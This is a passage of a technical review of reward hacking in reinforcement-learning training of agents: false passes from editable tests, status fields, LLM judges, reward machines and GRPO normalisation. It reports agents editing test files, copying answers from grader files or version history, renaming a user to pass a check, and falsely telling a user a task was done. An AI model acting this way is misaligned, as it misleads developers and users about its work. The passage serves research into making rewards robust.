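Every model in these experiments knew about the loopholes before training. The results therefore show that reward can turn a known shortcut into a model's main behaviour, but not how often a model would discover one unaided. The problems were also far too hard for these models, so honest attempts earned almost no reward.

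Tests can also pass regardless of what the agent does. *LEGO-RL* (2026), which describes a training system for coding agents, separates faults in the environment from shortcuts by the agent. In 2.5% of cases, the grader applied the reference fix itself, so a pass did not depend on the agent's work. Before the developers added defences against shortcuts, agents edited test files in 2.4% to 19.4% of cases and read the project's version history, where the fix may be visible, in 4.6% to 20.5%.

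An agent that copies the fix from the history does repair the code, so the pass is false only if the milestone was that the agent found the fix itself. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) attributes ordinary false positives to incomplete or misaligned tests, and reserves "reward hacking" for passing patches that the agent obtained in a way incompatible with legitimate debugging. Better tests can reduce ordinary false positives, but they cannot detect reward hacking in this sense, because the final code may be correct.

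### Status fields and records

A status field may not reflect the true state of a task, even though it often sits in the same database as the work it describes. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) presents a simulated task in which an agent has to reconcile orders with delivery records. The agent sees a score equal to the fraction of orders on its submitted list that it has marked complete. One tool marks an order complete whether or not the agent has reconciled it, and another removes orders from the list. A private verifier ignores the completion marks and requires a correct entry for every original order.

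Kezendirane compares three scripted attempts at a set of six orders:

| Attempt | Visible score | Fraction of orders correct | Score after undoing any shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enters all six from real evidence, gets three wrong, marks all six complete | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Reconciles three, marks all six complete | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reconciles three, removes the other three from the list | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

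The agent's actions produced the false score in all three attempts, so each is an induced false positive, including the one that resulted from honest mistakes. A developer who used the visible score as the potential would reward all three equally. Comparing the score with true progress does not distinguish them, since the gap is always 0.5. To identify the shortcuts, Kezendirane replays the recorded actions, restores the removed orders or clears the unsupported completion marks, and recalculates the score. Because the attempts are scripted, they don't show how often a model would choose each route.

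Accidental passes occur when the starting data already satisfy the check. Huang and colleagues found one in an environment that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had written for training. The agent being trained was supposed to use a valid qualification record to issue a permit. The verifier gave a reward of 0.2 for a record that was there from the start, so an agent that did nothing earned 0.2 without issuing a permit.

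Rewarding changes in potential would cancel this error, because the 0.2 would be part of the starting potential. The milestone would still be useless, since the agent could not get any reward for reaching it.

If a check identifies people by name, an agent may be able to pass it by renaming someone, much as it could by editing a status field. In a 2024 evaluation set in a simulated software company, an agent needed to ask a colleague a question but could not find them on the company's chat system, so it gave another user that colleague's name. A check that identified the recipient by name would have passed, even though the agent had not contacted the person who knew the answer. The agent was not in training, so no reward in that environment had taught it to do this.

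Checking the real state closes many of these loopholes but can leave part of the task unchecked. In another environment from Codex, the agent had to deliver audio clips by an authorised route and report accurately on the delivery. Huang and colleagues compared two rollouts in which the agent tried to deliver the clips without permission and the tool refused. One agent apologised for the error, while the other told the user that it had delivered the clips. Both later obtained permission and delivered the clips properly, and both received full reward because the verifier checked only the final state. It correctly confirmed the delivery but never checked whether the agent had reported accurately, which the milestone also required.

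### Counting tool calls

Some developers reward an agent just for calling tools, hoping that it will gather evidence before it answers. The count of calls is normally accurate, but a call doesn't show that the agent learned anything from it, so the agent can cause a false positive simply by making another call.

Experiments with models that answer questions about images show this clearly, although the tasks are much shorter than reconciling a month of invoices. These models can call tools, for example to zoom in on part of an image. *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning drove tool use towards zero while accuracy improved. A bonus for successful tool use raised the share of rollouts with at least one call from about 20% to 100%, but brought only marginal gains in accuracy.

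*Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, with a reward tied to tool use, the model often answered first and used the tools afterwards. Those extra calls could not have contributed to the answer.

Judging the purpose of each call does not necessarily solve the problem. In one training run in *Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026), the reward for calls depended on how well their goals fitted the task, but not on what they returned. Late in training, this reward rose while the reward for correct answers collapsed. In two other runs, the reward for calls also depended on the returned information, and the reward for correct answers stayed stable. The useful milestone was that the agent obtained information it needed, which neither a call nor a sensible reason for making it was enough to establish.

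### A language model's verdict

A language model can judge milestones that are hard to express in code, such as whether a message answers the user's question. The model makes accidental errors from the start, and training can teach an agent to cause more errors.

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) reports this during training in a simulated phone with email, messaging, calendar and other everyday apps. The verifier compares each action that changes something with an action from a correct solution. It requires an exact match for items such as email identifiers and uses a language model to compare free text. In the search tasks, the only such action is the final message with the answer, so the result depends almost entirely on the language model's judgment.

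The agent learned to fill this message with increasingly complex code-like text. In one example, it wrote that it could now count the calendar events for each contact, then added a long tangle of conditional statements. The message never named a contact, but the judge accepted it. Froger and colleagues then added a task-independent check on the message's style. *ARE* (2025), an earlier account of the same verifier, describes this as a general sanity check on the agent's messages. The check stopped the exploit in follow-up experiments.

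Froger and colleagues also tested the verifier on 450 hand-labelled rollouts. Of the rollouts that the full verifier passed, 99% were correct. For comparison, they gave a language model all the agent's actions and all the criteria and asked for a single verdict. Only 53% of the rollouts it passed were correct.

Even 53% flatters a judge on hard tasks, because precision depends on how many attempts succeed. Let s be the share of rollouts that succeeded and f the share of failed rollouts that the judge wrongly passed. The judge accepted 83% of the successes and agreed with the human labels 72% of the time, so

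0.53 = 0.83s / [0.83s + f(1 − s)] and 0.72 = 0.83s + (1 − f)(1 − s).

These equations give s ≈ 0.31 and f ≈ 0.33, so the judge passed about a third of all failures. If the same error rates held on a task with a 5% success rate, only about 12% of the judge's passes would be correct (0.0415 / (0.0415 + 0.3135)). The same calculation for the full verifier gives roughly 90%.

Neither estimate applies to an agent that trains against the verifier. The 450 rollouts came from running various models on the benchmark. The code-like messages appeared only when an agent had a reason to search for text that the judge would accept, so a developer who measured the judge's accuracy before training would not have seen them.

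### Why the shortcut is cheaper

Apart from faults in the environment, such as the preloaded record, nearly every false pass described here involved something the agent could write or change. A check isn't defective just because it reads something the agent writes, since even the strict verifier has to read the agent's list of matched invoices. A pass is good evidence that the agent did the work when matching the invoices is the only practical way to produce a correct list. A proxy check becomes exploitable when changing what it reads is much easier for the agent than changing the task state.

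Thaman describes a task in which an agent had to search a 50-megabyte log and list certain identifiers, which takes about eight tool calls if the agent does the work. OpenAI's o3 used two calls. It looked through the task folder, found a file of precomputed identifiers intended for the grader and copied them. The list was correct, so a check on its contents passed. Comparing an answer with a stored solution helps only if the agent can't read that solution.

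Developers most want milestone rewards for hard tasks, where passing a check without doing the work also saves the most effort. Honest work takes more effort as tasks get harder, but creating an empty file does not. Across all the models that Helff and colleagues tested, 40 answers in the ten easiest levels of the train puzzle were disguised or open lists, compared with 458 in the ten hardest. GPT-5-mini also submitted more lists when given more time to think, rising from none at its low reasoning setting to 32 at medium and 84 at high.

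Reinforcement learning probably strengthens the tendency to take such shortcuts, though the evidence from finished models is indirect. Thaman compared DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3, which share an architecture and initial training. DeepSeek then trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning and V3 mainly on example answers. R1-Zero exploited the tasks in 13.9% of runs and V3 in 0.6%. Their later training also differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not account for the whole difference.

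## False events in reward machines

If an agent creates an empty report.csv and later deletes it, a check on the current files stops passing and the potential falls again. Some rewards, however, depend on the order of events. For example, delivering a report should count only after the agent has built one. Developers can write such rewards as reward machines, which keep a record of past events. A false event stays in that record and can still affect the reward after the file that caused it is deleted.

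### States, events and labels

*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that must fetch coffee and take it to an office. The machine starts in state u₀ and moves to u₁ when the robot reaches the coffee. If the robot then reaches the office, the machine moves to a final state and gives a reward of 1. Reaching the office without coffee gives no reward, because that event doesn't trigger a transition out of u₀.

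A simple reward machine consists of a finite set of states U, a starting state, a set of final states and two functions. At each step, a separate labelling function L lists the events that hold:

σ = L(s, a, s′),

where s is the environment's state, a the agent's action and s′ the next state. The machine then moves from u to δᵤ(u, σ) and gives the reward δᵣ(u, σ). The reward depends on the pair (s, u), so ordinary training methods work if the agent also sees u.

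The machine receives no information about the task except σ. Toro Icarte and colleagues assume that σ contains exactly the events that are true. In practice, the labelling function that produces σ has to be written or trained. In *ARM-FM* (2025), language models write it as code, along with the machine. A labelling function is a set of milestone checks, and it can fail in the same ways as other milestone checks.

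Developers can also put a potential on the machine's states. *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes an automatic method, which treats the machine as a small decision problem, calculates the value V(u) of each state and sets Φ(s, u) = V(u). Parać, Nodari and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels*, use distance instead:

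Φ(u) = |U| − d(u, u_A),

where |U| is the number of states and d is the smallest number of transitions from u to the accepting state u_A, which stands for success. Neither potential depends on the environment's state, so the files can change while Φ stays the same.

### An empty report in a three-event machine

Suppose the invoice developer replaces the three separate checks with a machine that advances on three events in order: data loaded, report built, report delivered. It moves from u₀ through u₁ and u₂ to u₃ and gives a reward of 1 on the last transition. The distance formula, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, gives these states potentials of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

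The labels for loading and delivery are always correct, and delivery means that report.csv has reached the accounts department. But the label for "report built" fires whenever report.csv exists. The table compares the reward machine with a plain potential, the fraction of the three checks that currently pass.

| Step | What the agent does | Event reported | Plain Φ | Machine state | Machine Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
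| 5 | Loads the data | Data loaded | 1/3 | u₁ | 1/3 |
| 6 | Creates an empty report.csv | Report built (false) | 2/3 | u₂ | 2/3 |
| 8 | Deletes the file | None | 1/3 | u₂ | 2/3 |
| 45 | Builds a correct report | Report built (true) | 2/3 | u₂ | 2/3 |

Under the plain potential, the agent loses the credit at step 8 and regains it at step 45. The machine has no transition back to u₁, so its potential stays at 2/3. The agent also gets no reward for the correct report, because it already received that reward for the false event. If the rollout is cut off at step 30 and the developer keeps the final potential with λ = 0.25, the agent keeps 0.167 under the machine and 0.083 under the plain potential.

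A developer could add a transition from u₂ back to u₁ that fires when report.csv disappears. That would fix the case in the table, but not the case where an empty file stays in the folder.

The harm is much larger if the agent sends the empty file to the accounts department at step 10 instead of deleting it. The delivery label is correct, since the file did arrive. This event would have had no effect in u₁, but the earlier false label moved the machine to u₂, where delivery completes the task and gives the full reward of 1. With γ = 0.99, the forged delivery is worth 0.91 at the start of the rollout, while an honest delivery at step 50 is worth 0.61, so even an agent that could always do the job properly would earn more by forging the report.

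The policy-invariance theorem doesn't help, because this reward of 1 is part of the main reward, and the theorem preserves the main reward's ranking, which puts forging first. The problem is easy to overlook because "report built" looks like a progress check that earns only a little shaping reward, but in the machine it also determines whether the agent can earn the final reward.

If a strict verifier determines the main reward and the reward machine supplies only the potential, a false event affects only the shaping. The theorem then applies again, as long as the developer sets the final potential to zero.

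Missed events also affect later rewards. If the label doesn't fire for a correct report, the machine stays in u₁ and the delivery earns nothing.

### Keeping a probability for each machine state

Research on wrong labels has mostly dealt with imperfect sensors, such as a car camera that can't reliably tell whether a traffic light is red. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen et al., 2022) and *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen et al., 2024) compare ways for an agent to estimate the reward machine's state when it has only an imperfect model of the labels.

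The naive method treats the model's most likely labels as true and uses them to update its estimate of the reward machine's state. Each estimate starts from the previous one, so a single error carries over into all later estimates.

An alternative is to keep a belief, which assigns a probability b(u) to every machine state. After each step, the agent updates it by

b_new(u) = Σ b_old(u′) · P(σ) · 1[δᵤ(u′, σ) = u],

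where the sum runs over all previous states u′ and all possible sets of events σ. P(σ) is the probability that the label model gives to σ, and the last factor is 1 if σ would move the machine from u′ to u and 0 otherwise. If the invoice machine is certainly in u₁ and "report built" has probability 0.3, the new belief is 0.7 for u₁ and 0.3 for u₂.

This rule, known as independent belief updating, treats every label as new evidence. Li and colleagues illustrate the mistake with a robot that has to dig up gold and take it to a depot. The robot can't reliably distinguish gold from iron pyrite, and its label model gives one cell a 0.3 chance of containing gold. After one dig there, the rule correctly sets the belief that the robot has gold to 0.3. It then raises the belief to 0.51 after two digs, and to 1 − 0.7ᵏ after k digs. But digging again in the same cell can't make gold more likely, because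 either every dig there yields gold or none does.

The third method estimates the machine's state from the whole history. In the gold task, it updates its estimate only on the first dig in each cell. In larger environments, Li and colleagues trained a recurrent neural network to predict the machine's state. This kind of network carries information forward from step to step.

They describe how agents using each method behaved in three environments:

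| Method | Gold mining | Traffic light | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely label | Digs up pyrite from a cell rated 0.6 and goes to the depot | Reverses through the junction, even on red | Enters and does the chores |
| Independent belief updating | Digs repeatedly in the same cells | Waits for green | Wanders around outside |
| Estimate from the whole history | Digs in several cells | Waits for green | Enters and does the chores |

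The driving agent has only a forward-facing camera, so it can't see the light while reversing. The light is red less than half the time, so the naive method outputs that the agent has not run a red light. In the kitchen, each of three chores has a one-in-three chance of needing no work, but the agent can't see which ones need work until it goes in. Independent updating applies that chance again at every step. After ten steps outside, it gives each chore a 98% chance of being done, although nothing in the kitchen has changed.

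In the 2022 paper, Li and colleagues varied the size of the label errors in a version of the gold task. All the methods were nearly optimal with correct labels. The naive method also worked with small errors in every cell, but failed when the model put even one cell on the wrong side of 0.5. The average accuracy of the labels can therefore be a poor guide to how much their errors harm performance. Independent updating did poorly overall, and a version that accounted for repeated digs was much more robust.

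In all the 2024 environments, estimating from the whole history worked about as well as having the true labels. But training the recurrent network required the true machine states, and a developer who has those could base the reward on them directly.

Li and colleagues also assumed that the agent received the true reward during training, so a false label could mislead the agent about its progress but could not earn it any reward.

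### Rewarding the belief

Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, calculate the reward from the belief itself. Their machines give 1 for success, −1 for unrecoverable failure and 0 otherwise. The reward at each step is the increase in the probability of success minus the increase in the probability of failure:

r = [b_new(u_A) − b_old(u_A)] − [b_new(u_R) − b_old(u_R)],

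where u_R is the rejecting state. Without discounting, these rewards telescope. If both probabilities start at about zero, the return is the final probability of success minus the final probability of failure. If the invoice machine is in u₂ with probability 0.3 when the agent delivers the file, the agent earns 0.3 instead of 1.

Parac and colleagues also add a shaping reward based on the average potential under the belief, Σ b(u)Φ(u). Their potential is highest at success instead of being zero there, so a final potential remains in the return as well.

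The probabilities come from Bayes' rule. Suppose 2 of the 108 squares in an office have coffee, and a sensor is right 99% of the time whether or not coffee is present. The probability that a detection is correct is

(0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65.

Even a very accurate sensor gives many false alarms for a rare event. Milestones are rare because an agent reaches each one at only one step of a long rollout.

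Both papers by this group also learn the machine from noisy labels instead of having someone write it. The method, Prob-IRM, works as follows:

1. The agent attempts the task, and the program records the probability of each event at each step.
2. The program draws several definite event histories from these probabilities.
3. A logic-learning system looks for a short machine that accepts the successful histories, rejects the failures and does neither for unfinished ones. It pays a penalty for each history it gets wrong, so it can ignore unlikely ones.
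4. The agent trains with this machine. If the final beliefs disagree too much with the true outcomes, the program learns a new one.

The method assumes that the program receives the true outcome of each rollout, which Parac and colleagues suggest a human supervisor could provide. Prob-IRM uses this outcome to correct the reward machine, while the agent's reward still comes from the belief. In the invoice task, a strict verifier could check whether each rollout succeeded, but the developer could then also use the verifier for the main reward.

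Parać and colleagues tested the method in 2024 on a grid-shaped office with three tasks: fetching coffee, fetching coffee and mail, and visiting four places in order. They varied the noise by making detections correct with probability 0.9, 0.8 or 0.5. When only the sensors for the first events the tasks required were noisy, agents usually did about as well as those given a handwritten reward machine. The exceptions were the coffee-and-mail task at 0.5 and the four-place task at 0.8 and 0.5. When all three sensors relevant to the coffee task were noisy, training at 0.5 did not finish within 24 hours, and the method was reliable only down to a probability of about 0.75.

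The 2026 experiments added a task in continuous space, where the agent has to touch moving coloured balls in a given order. Parac and colleagues compared Prob-IRM with three alternatives: a handwritten machine with belief tracking, a method called ISA that learns a machine but treats the labels as true, and a recurrent network with no machine. They used sensors with 100%, 90% and 80% accuracy.

Prob-IRM came close to the handwritten machine in every setting except the four-place task at 80%, where one difficult set of maps lowered the average. ISA solved the office tasks with perfect labels but did much worse with noise. The recurrent network solved none of the office tasks reliably.

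These successes were on short tasks. When Parac and colleagues held accuracy at 80% and varied the number of places to visit, performance was high for up to three places, began to fall at four and dropped sharply at five. An agent that builds a data warehouse has more than five milestones.

In another test, with all three coffee-task sensors noisy, the learned machine did better than the correct handwritten one. In the handwritten machine, small chances of a false event added up at every step, and rollouts could end early because the belief gave success the higher probability. That probability grew more slowly in the learned machine.

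*RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) uses knowledge about the task to catch some false events. A language model writes the reward machine, and a vision-language model labels camera images. If the agent has to unlock a drawer before opening it, the machine includes that requirement, so a false "drawer open" label can't complete the task while the drawer is locked. The belief update also uses each label's true-positive and false-positive rates, estimated by comparing it with the correct labels on a sample of rollouts. This approach had higher success rates than earlier rewards based on vision-language models in all three test environments.

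An ordering requirement can catch only events that happen out of order. The invoice agent creates its empty report after loading the data, which is the required order, so the requirement doesn't catch it.

### When the agent chooses where the label is wrong

In one environment from Li and colleagues' 2024 paper, a simulated robot car had to touch a pillar of a named colour. The labels were least certain at the distance where a touch began to count, but the trained agents could drive closer, where the label was clear. They had a reason to do this because their reward depended on a real touch. An agent whose reward depends on the label would instead gain by finding situations where the label is wrong in its favour.

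Error rates don't capture this. Suppose the invoice developer tests the "report built" label on ordinary rollouts. It fires on 95% of the steps where the agent really completes a report and on 5% of other steps, and a report is completed on 2% of steps. When the label fires, the probability of a real report is

(0.95 × 0.02) / (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) ≈ 0.28.

If the machine is certain about the other two events, delivering an empty file now earns 0.28 instead of 1. An honest report triggers the same label, so belief tracking cuts its reward to 0.28 too. If honest work succeeds with probability p and otherwise earns nothing, its average reward is 0.28p, so forging still earns more unless p is 1.

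The 5% error rate was also averaged over rollouts in which the agent rarely created empty files, so it is out of date once training has made them common. Suppose the developer measures it again and the label now fires on half of the steps without a completed report. The probability of a real report falls to about 4%, and both forging and honest work earn almost nothing.

Independent updating makes the problem worse, because the agent can trigger the label repeatedly. If it deletes and recreates the empty file until the label has fired ten times, the belief that a report exists rises to 1 − 0.72¹⁰, or about 96%. Parac and colleagues describe the same weakness in their own method. In their example, an agent stays on one square while the coffee sensor keeps firing, and the belief that it has coffee rises from 0.65 to 0.96 in three readings. They found little practical effect in their experiments.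 The extra confidence does no harm in the example because the coffee is there, but if the sensor gave a persistent false alarm, the agent would earn reward just by waiting.

One of their tests comes closer to this situation by replacing the random sensor errors with trained classifiers, which tend to repeat the same mistake on the same input. Agents ended up with suboptimal policies whether the reward machine was learned or handwritten. The classifiers also missed real events and varied widely in accuracy, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of repeated false alarms.

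Counting repeated labels only once, as in the whole-history version of the gold task, would stop the agent from raising the belief by recreating the file, but a single empty file would still earn as much reward as a real report. To make honest work the better choice, the developer needs a label that responds differently to the two, such as one that compares the matches in the file with the invoices.

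## How group-relative training amplifies small milestone rewards

The comparisons so far have used raw rewards, but the training program first converts each reward into an advantage, a number that sets how strongly the program encourages or discourages the actions in a rollout. In one common method, this conversion can make a tiny milestone reward count as much as the reward for finishing the task.

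### Four failed attempts

The method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. It samples a group of rollouts of the same task and gives rollout i, with reward Rᵢ, the advantage

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − group mean) / (group standard deviation + ε).

The standard deviation measures the spread of the group's rewards, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training then makes the actions in a rollout more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

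If the reward is only pass or fail and every rollout fails, all the advantages are zero. If the developer also rewards milestones and keeps the final potential, the milestone rewards are the only thing that varies in such a group, so they become its whole objective. Suppose four attempts at the invoice task all fail:

| Rollout | Φ | Reward at λ = 0.25 | Reward at λ = 0.025 | Advantage at either λ |
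|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saves nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.28 |
| Saves an incomplete report | 0.3 | 0.075 | 0.0075 | −0.47 |
| Saves an incomplete report and a summary | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.015 | +0.34 |
| Forges all three files | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.025 | +1.42 |

Cutting λ tenfold makes both the differences between rewards and the standard deviation ten times smaller, so the advantages stay the same. Making the bonus small therefore gives no protection in these groups, unless the spread is so small that ε dominates the denominator, a case that *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) describes. With ε at 10⁻⁶, a common default, λ would have to be about 0.000003 just to halve the advantages above.

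The weight of an individual check can cancel out of the advantage too. If three rollouts end at Φ = 0 and the fourth passes one check worth 0.01, the fourth gets an advantage of +1.73, the largest possible in a group of four. It would get the same advantage if the check were worth 1. An accidental pass on a trivial check can therefore determine the group's entire contribution to the update. *RAGEN-2* (2026) reports more generally that when GRPO divides by the standard deviation, tasks with little variation in reward produce disproportionately noisy updates.

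A forged rollout also changes the advantages of the others, and *STAR-GRPO* (2026) treats this as a structural weakness of the method. If the fourth agent had saved nothing instead of forging, the rollout with the incomplete report would have had an advantage of +0.30. The forgery lowers this to −0.47, so training discourages an attempt that it would otherwise have encouraged.

One success in the group is enough to make training discourage the forgery instead of reinforcing it. If the first agent reconciles the invoices correctly and earns 1.25, the forger's advantage falls to −0.38. But at a 1% success rate, 79% of groups contain no success even with 24 rollouts per group, the size that Hu and colleagues use.

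This raises the success rate that honest work needs to compete with forging. Honest work has the higher expected reward if it succeeds more than 15% of the time at λ = 0.25, or more than about 2% at λ = 0.025. In GRPO groups with two honest attempts and two forgeries, it has the higher average advantage only if it succeeds more than about 39% of the time at λ = 0.25, and cutting λ to 0.025 lowers this threshold only to 37%. When both honest attempts fail, they get an advantage of −1 and the forgeries get +1, whatever λ is. When one succeeds, its advantage can't exceed 1.73, however large its reward. Larger groups help because fewer of them lack a success, but in groups of eight with four of each, the threshold at λ = 0.025 is still about 25%.

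Hu and colleagues' 20-percentage-point limit applies to expected reward, so it doesn't limit what training favours once the program divides by the group's standard deviation.

### The Dark Room experiments

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, tested this cancellation in training runs. Most runs used ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks in which an agent has up to 50 steps and earns 10 for success and 0 for failure. At each step, the agent also had to predict features of its next observation, such as its location. A program scored the prediction from 0 to 1 and added the change in this score, multiplied by λ = 0.1, to the agent's reward. These additions telescope, so they could change a rollout's return by at most 0.1, or 1% of the reward for success.

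Even so, all eleven runs that kept this reward under ordinary GRPO with no safeguard collapsed, across different model sizes, coefficients and group sizes. The one exception to the pattern was a synthetic environment where agents hardly ever succeeded, so there was little performance to lose.

On ALFWorld, the collapsed agents predicted their observations perfectly, used all 50 steps and solved almost no tasks. Wang replayed one of them and found that it repeated its previous action 93% of the time and visited an average of 1.25 locations per attempt, compared with 4.6 for a healthy agent. The paper's title refers to an old puzzle about why a creature that wants to avoid surprises doesn't sit in a dark room.

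Wang explains the collapse with a short proposition. In a group where every rollout fails, rollout i has the reward

Rᵢ = C + λsᵢ − pᵢ,

where C is the task reward they all share, sᵢ is the rollout's total shaping before scaling, and pᵢ is its total penalty for invalid actions. If λ times the spread of s is much larger than both the spread of p and ε, the advantage approaches

(sᵢ − mean of s) / (standard deviation of s),

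which doesn't contain λ. If the penalties vary much more than the shaping, they take over the advantage instead. The coefficient matters only between these extremes. For the invoice developer, this means that a penalty for invalid commands could weaken the milestone reward in an all-fail group, but training would then mostly teach the agent to avoid invalid commands.

Runs with λ at 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 were consistent with this. The largest advantages were about ±7.3, ±9.1 and ±7.2, with no trend as λ increased, and the agents ended with success rates of 1%, 0% and 1%. Without the prediction reward, the same training reached 49.5%.

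The collapse reinforced itself because agents succeeded less as they became more predictable, so more groups had no success and the prediction reward controlled more of the training. In the two runs where Wang tracked it, the share of all-fail groups climbed to 100% and stayed there. Reducing λ to zero late in training did not restore success, and neither did removing the division 70 steps after a collapse. By then the agents behaved almost identically, so training had nothing to compare. The invoice agent could get stuck in the same way. If all four rollouts forge the files, they all earn 0.25, so every advantage is zero and training does not discourage forging.

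Several changes prevented the collapse when Wang made them early enough:

| Training on ALFWorld, 4-billion-parameter model | Final success rate |
|---|---|
| Prediction reward, ordinary GRPO | 1.0% |
| No prediction reward, ordinary GRPO | 49.5% |
| Prediction reward, no division by the standard deviation | 51.6% |
| No prediction reward, no division by the standard deviation | 52.6% |
| Prediction reward, all-fail groups removed | 39.6% |
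| Prediction reward, λ reduced to zero early in training | 40.1% |

Most of these figures come from single runs and small validation sets, so differences of a few points mean little, but the gap between 1% and about 40% or more is too large to be noise. Removing the division worked better than filtering out the all-fail groups, probably because filtering discarded 23% to 77% of the training samples at each step.

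Wang rewarded prediction accuracy rather than milestones, so only some of these findings apply to milestone rewards. The cancellation still occurs, because it requires only a reward that varies while the task reward doesn't. The collapse may not occur, because an agent can maximise prediction accuracy by doing nothing, whereas an accurate milestone rewards real work. This is why Hu and colleagues consider amplification safe for their potential.

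A forged milestone is more like the prediction reward, since the agent controls it and can collect it without doing the task. Wang's other runs suggest that this control matters. A random reward with the same variance, which the agent could not influence, cut success to 23.4% but never caused a complete collapse. But control isn't sufficient, since a reward for improvements in prediction accuracy, which the agent could influence, also lowered success without a collapse. We can therefore reasonably expect GRPO to amplify a forged milestone, but it is less certain that the agent would stop doing the task altogether.

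### Filtering by the wrong score

Removing all-fail groups protects the agent only if the filter detects them. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong and samples new ones to refill the batch. In verl, a widely used open-source training program, the developer chooses which number the filter compares. If that number is the total reward, the filter keeps an all-fail group whose answers earned different milestone rewards, because their totals differ.

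Yu (2026), in *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*, measured how much this choice matters. The models solved mathematics problems, with five answers per problem and 40 training steps. A correct answer earned 1, and every answer lost up to 0.3 depending on its length, so the best-scoring wrong answer was the shortest. Yu compared three rules for deciding which groups to ignore:

| Groups ignored | School maths (GSM8K), 1.5 billion parameters | Harder maths (MATH), 1.5 billion | MATH, 7 billion |
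|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Those with equal total rewards | 4.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Those with all answers right or all wrong | 75.4% | 52.4% | 64.7% |

The GSM8K figures are averages of four runs, and the model started at about 71.5%. Before training collapsed, the filter on total reward removed only about 2 of the 32 groups in each batch, compared with 16 to 24 for the filter on correctness. It removed all 32 only after the collapse, when the model gave identical answers. Smaller penalties didn't help, and at λ = 0.1 the two unsafe rules ended at 5.5% and 3.3%.

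Yu then repeated the GSM8K comparison in verl's own version of DAPO, changing only the filter setting. When the filter used total reward, the program never refilled a batch in 40 steps, and accuracy fell to 16.0%. When the filter used correctness, the program refilled the batch in 29 of 40 steps, and accuracy rose to 76.3%. The program gave no warning in the first case, so a developer could easily think the filter was working.

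Two other rewards did not cause a collapse within 40 steps. One favoured the longest wrong answer. The other, much like a keyword check, gave a higher score to wrong answers that included the expected answer marker, and accuracy stayed between 73.6% and 76.9% under all three rules. Yu ran each case only once, but the contrast makes sense because a model can write the marker and still solve the problem, whereas a one-token answer has no room for a solution. By the same reasoning, adding "reconciled" to a summary should do less damage than replacing the matching script with one that does nothing.

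Hu and colleagues filter by total reward to keep groups in which every attempt fails but milestone rewards differ. A developer who filters by task outcome loses what the model could learn from those groups, so the choice depends on how much the developer trusts the milestone checks.

### Leaving out the division

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) distinguishes the main methods by how they treat the group's standard deviation. GRPO divides by it, DAPO also discards groups where it is zero, and Dr. GRPO leaves it out, so the advantage is the reward minus the group mean. With Dr. GRPO, the forger's advantage in the all-fail invoice group falls from 1.42 to 0.131, and a tenfold cut in λ reduces it to 0.013. In the group where one agent succeeds, that agent's advantage is 0.82, about six times the forger's 0.131 in the all-fail group.

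Subtracting the mean avoids the problem caused by dividing. Gao, Shi and colleagues explain in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) that if each rollout's reward depends only on that rollout, subtracting the group mean reduces noise without changing the direction of the expected update. Training therefore follows the expected reward, and the 15% threshold for the invoice agent applies again. Forging still earns more expected reward below that threshold, but the developer can lower the threshold by reducing λ.

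In Yu's experiments, leaving out the division prevented the collapse even without a filter. Accuracy ended at 71.8% on GSM8K with the smaller model and 67.5% on MATH with the larger one, compared with 8.0% and 0% under ordinary GRPO. But these models solved many of the problems from the start. On tasks with almost no successes, there may be few large advantages to outweigh the forgeries. Adam, the optimiser in these experiments, also divides its steps by the size of recent gradients, so it could reverse much of the reduction in update size that comes from smaller advantages.

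How much this remedy harms performance depends on the rewards. With ordinary rewards on GSM8K, *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) found that four changes to GRPO's normalisation, two of which left out the standard deviation, gave average accuracies between 49.7% and 53.7%, compared with 52.6% for the standard version. *GDPO* (2026) rewarded models both for correct tool calls and for using the right format. Models trained with ordinary GRPO used the right format 76% of the time, but when the division by the standard deviation was removed, that fell to 0%, though average accuracy hardly changed. Without amplification, a model may fail to learn behaviour that the developer wants but rewards only slightly.

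Another option is to divide, but apply the coefficient afterwards, where it can't cancel. Yang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, do this in all-fail groups only. There, the advantage is

λ(Pᵢ − mean of P) / (standard deviation of P + ε),

where Pᵢ is the fraction of steps that brought rollout i to an observation it had not seen before. They skip the calculation if P hardly varies, so that trivial differences don't become large advantages. This improved several training methods on ALFWorld and WebShop. But when Yang and colleagues resumed failed rollouts from where they had stopped, those with higher P were not significantly more likely to succeed. The reward seems to help by encouraging exploration and may not measure progress at all.

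Wang's results with a similar method were worse. Normalising the prediction reward separately and capping its contribution at λ prevented a collapse, but the success rates in two runs were 27.9% and 32.1%, compared with 42.9% and 40.7% in the corresponding runs without the reward. The cap limits the reward's influence, but normalisation still gives tiny differences the same weight as large ones.

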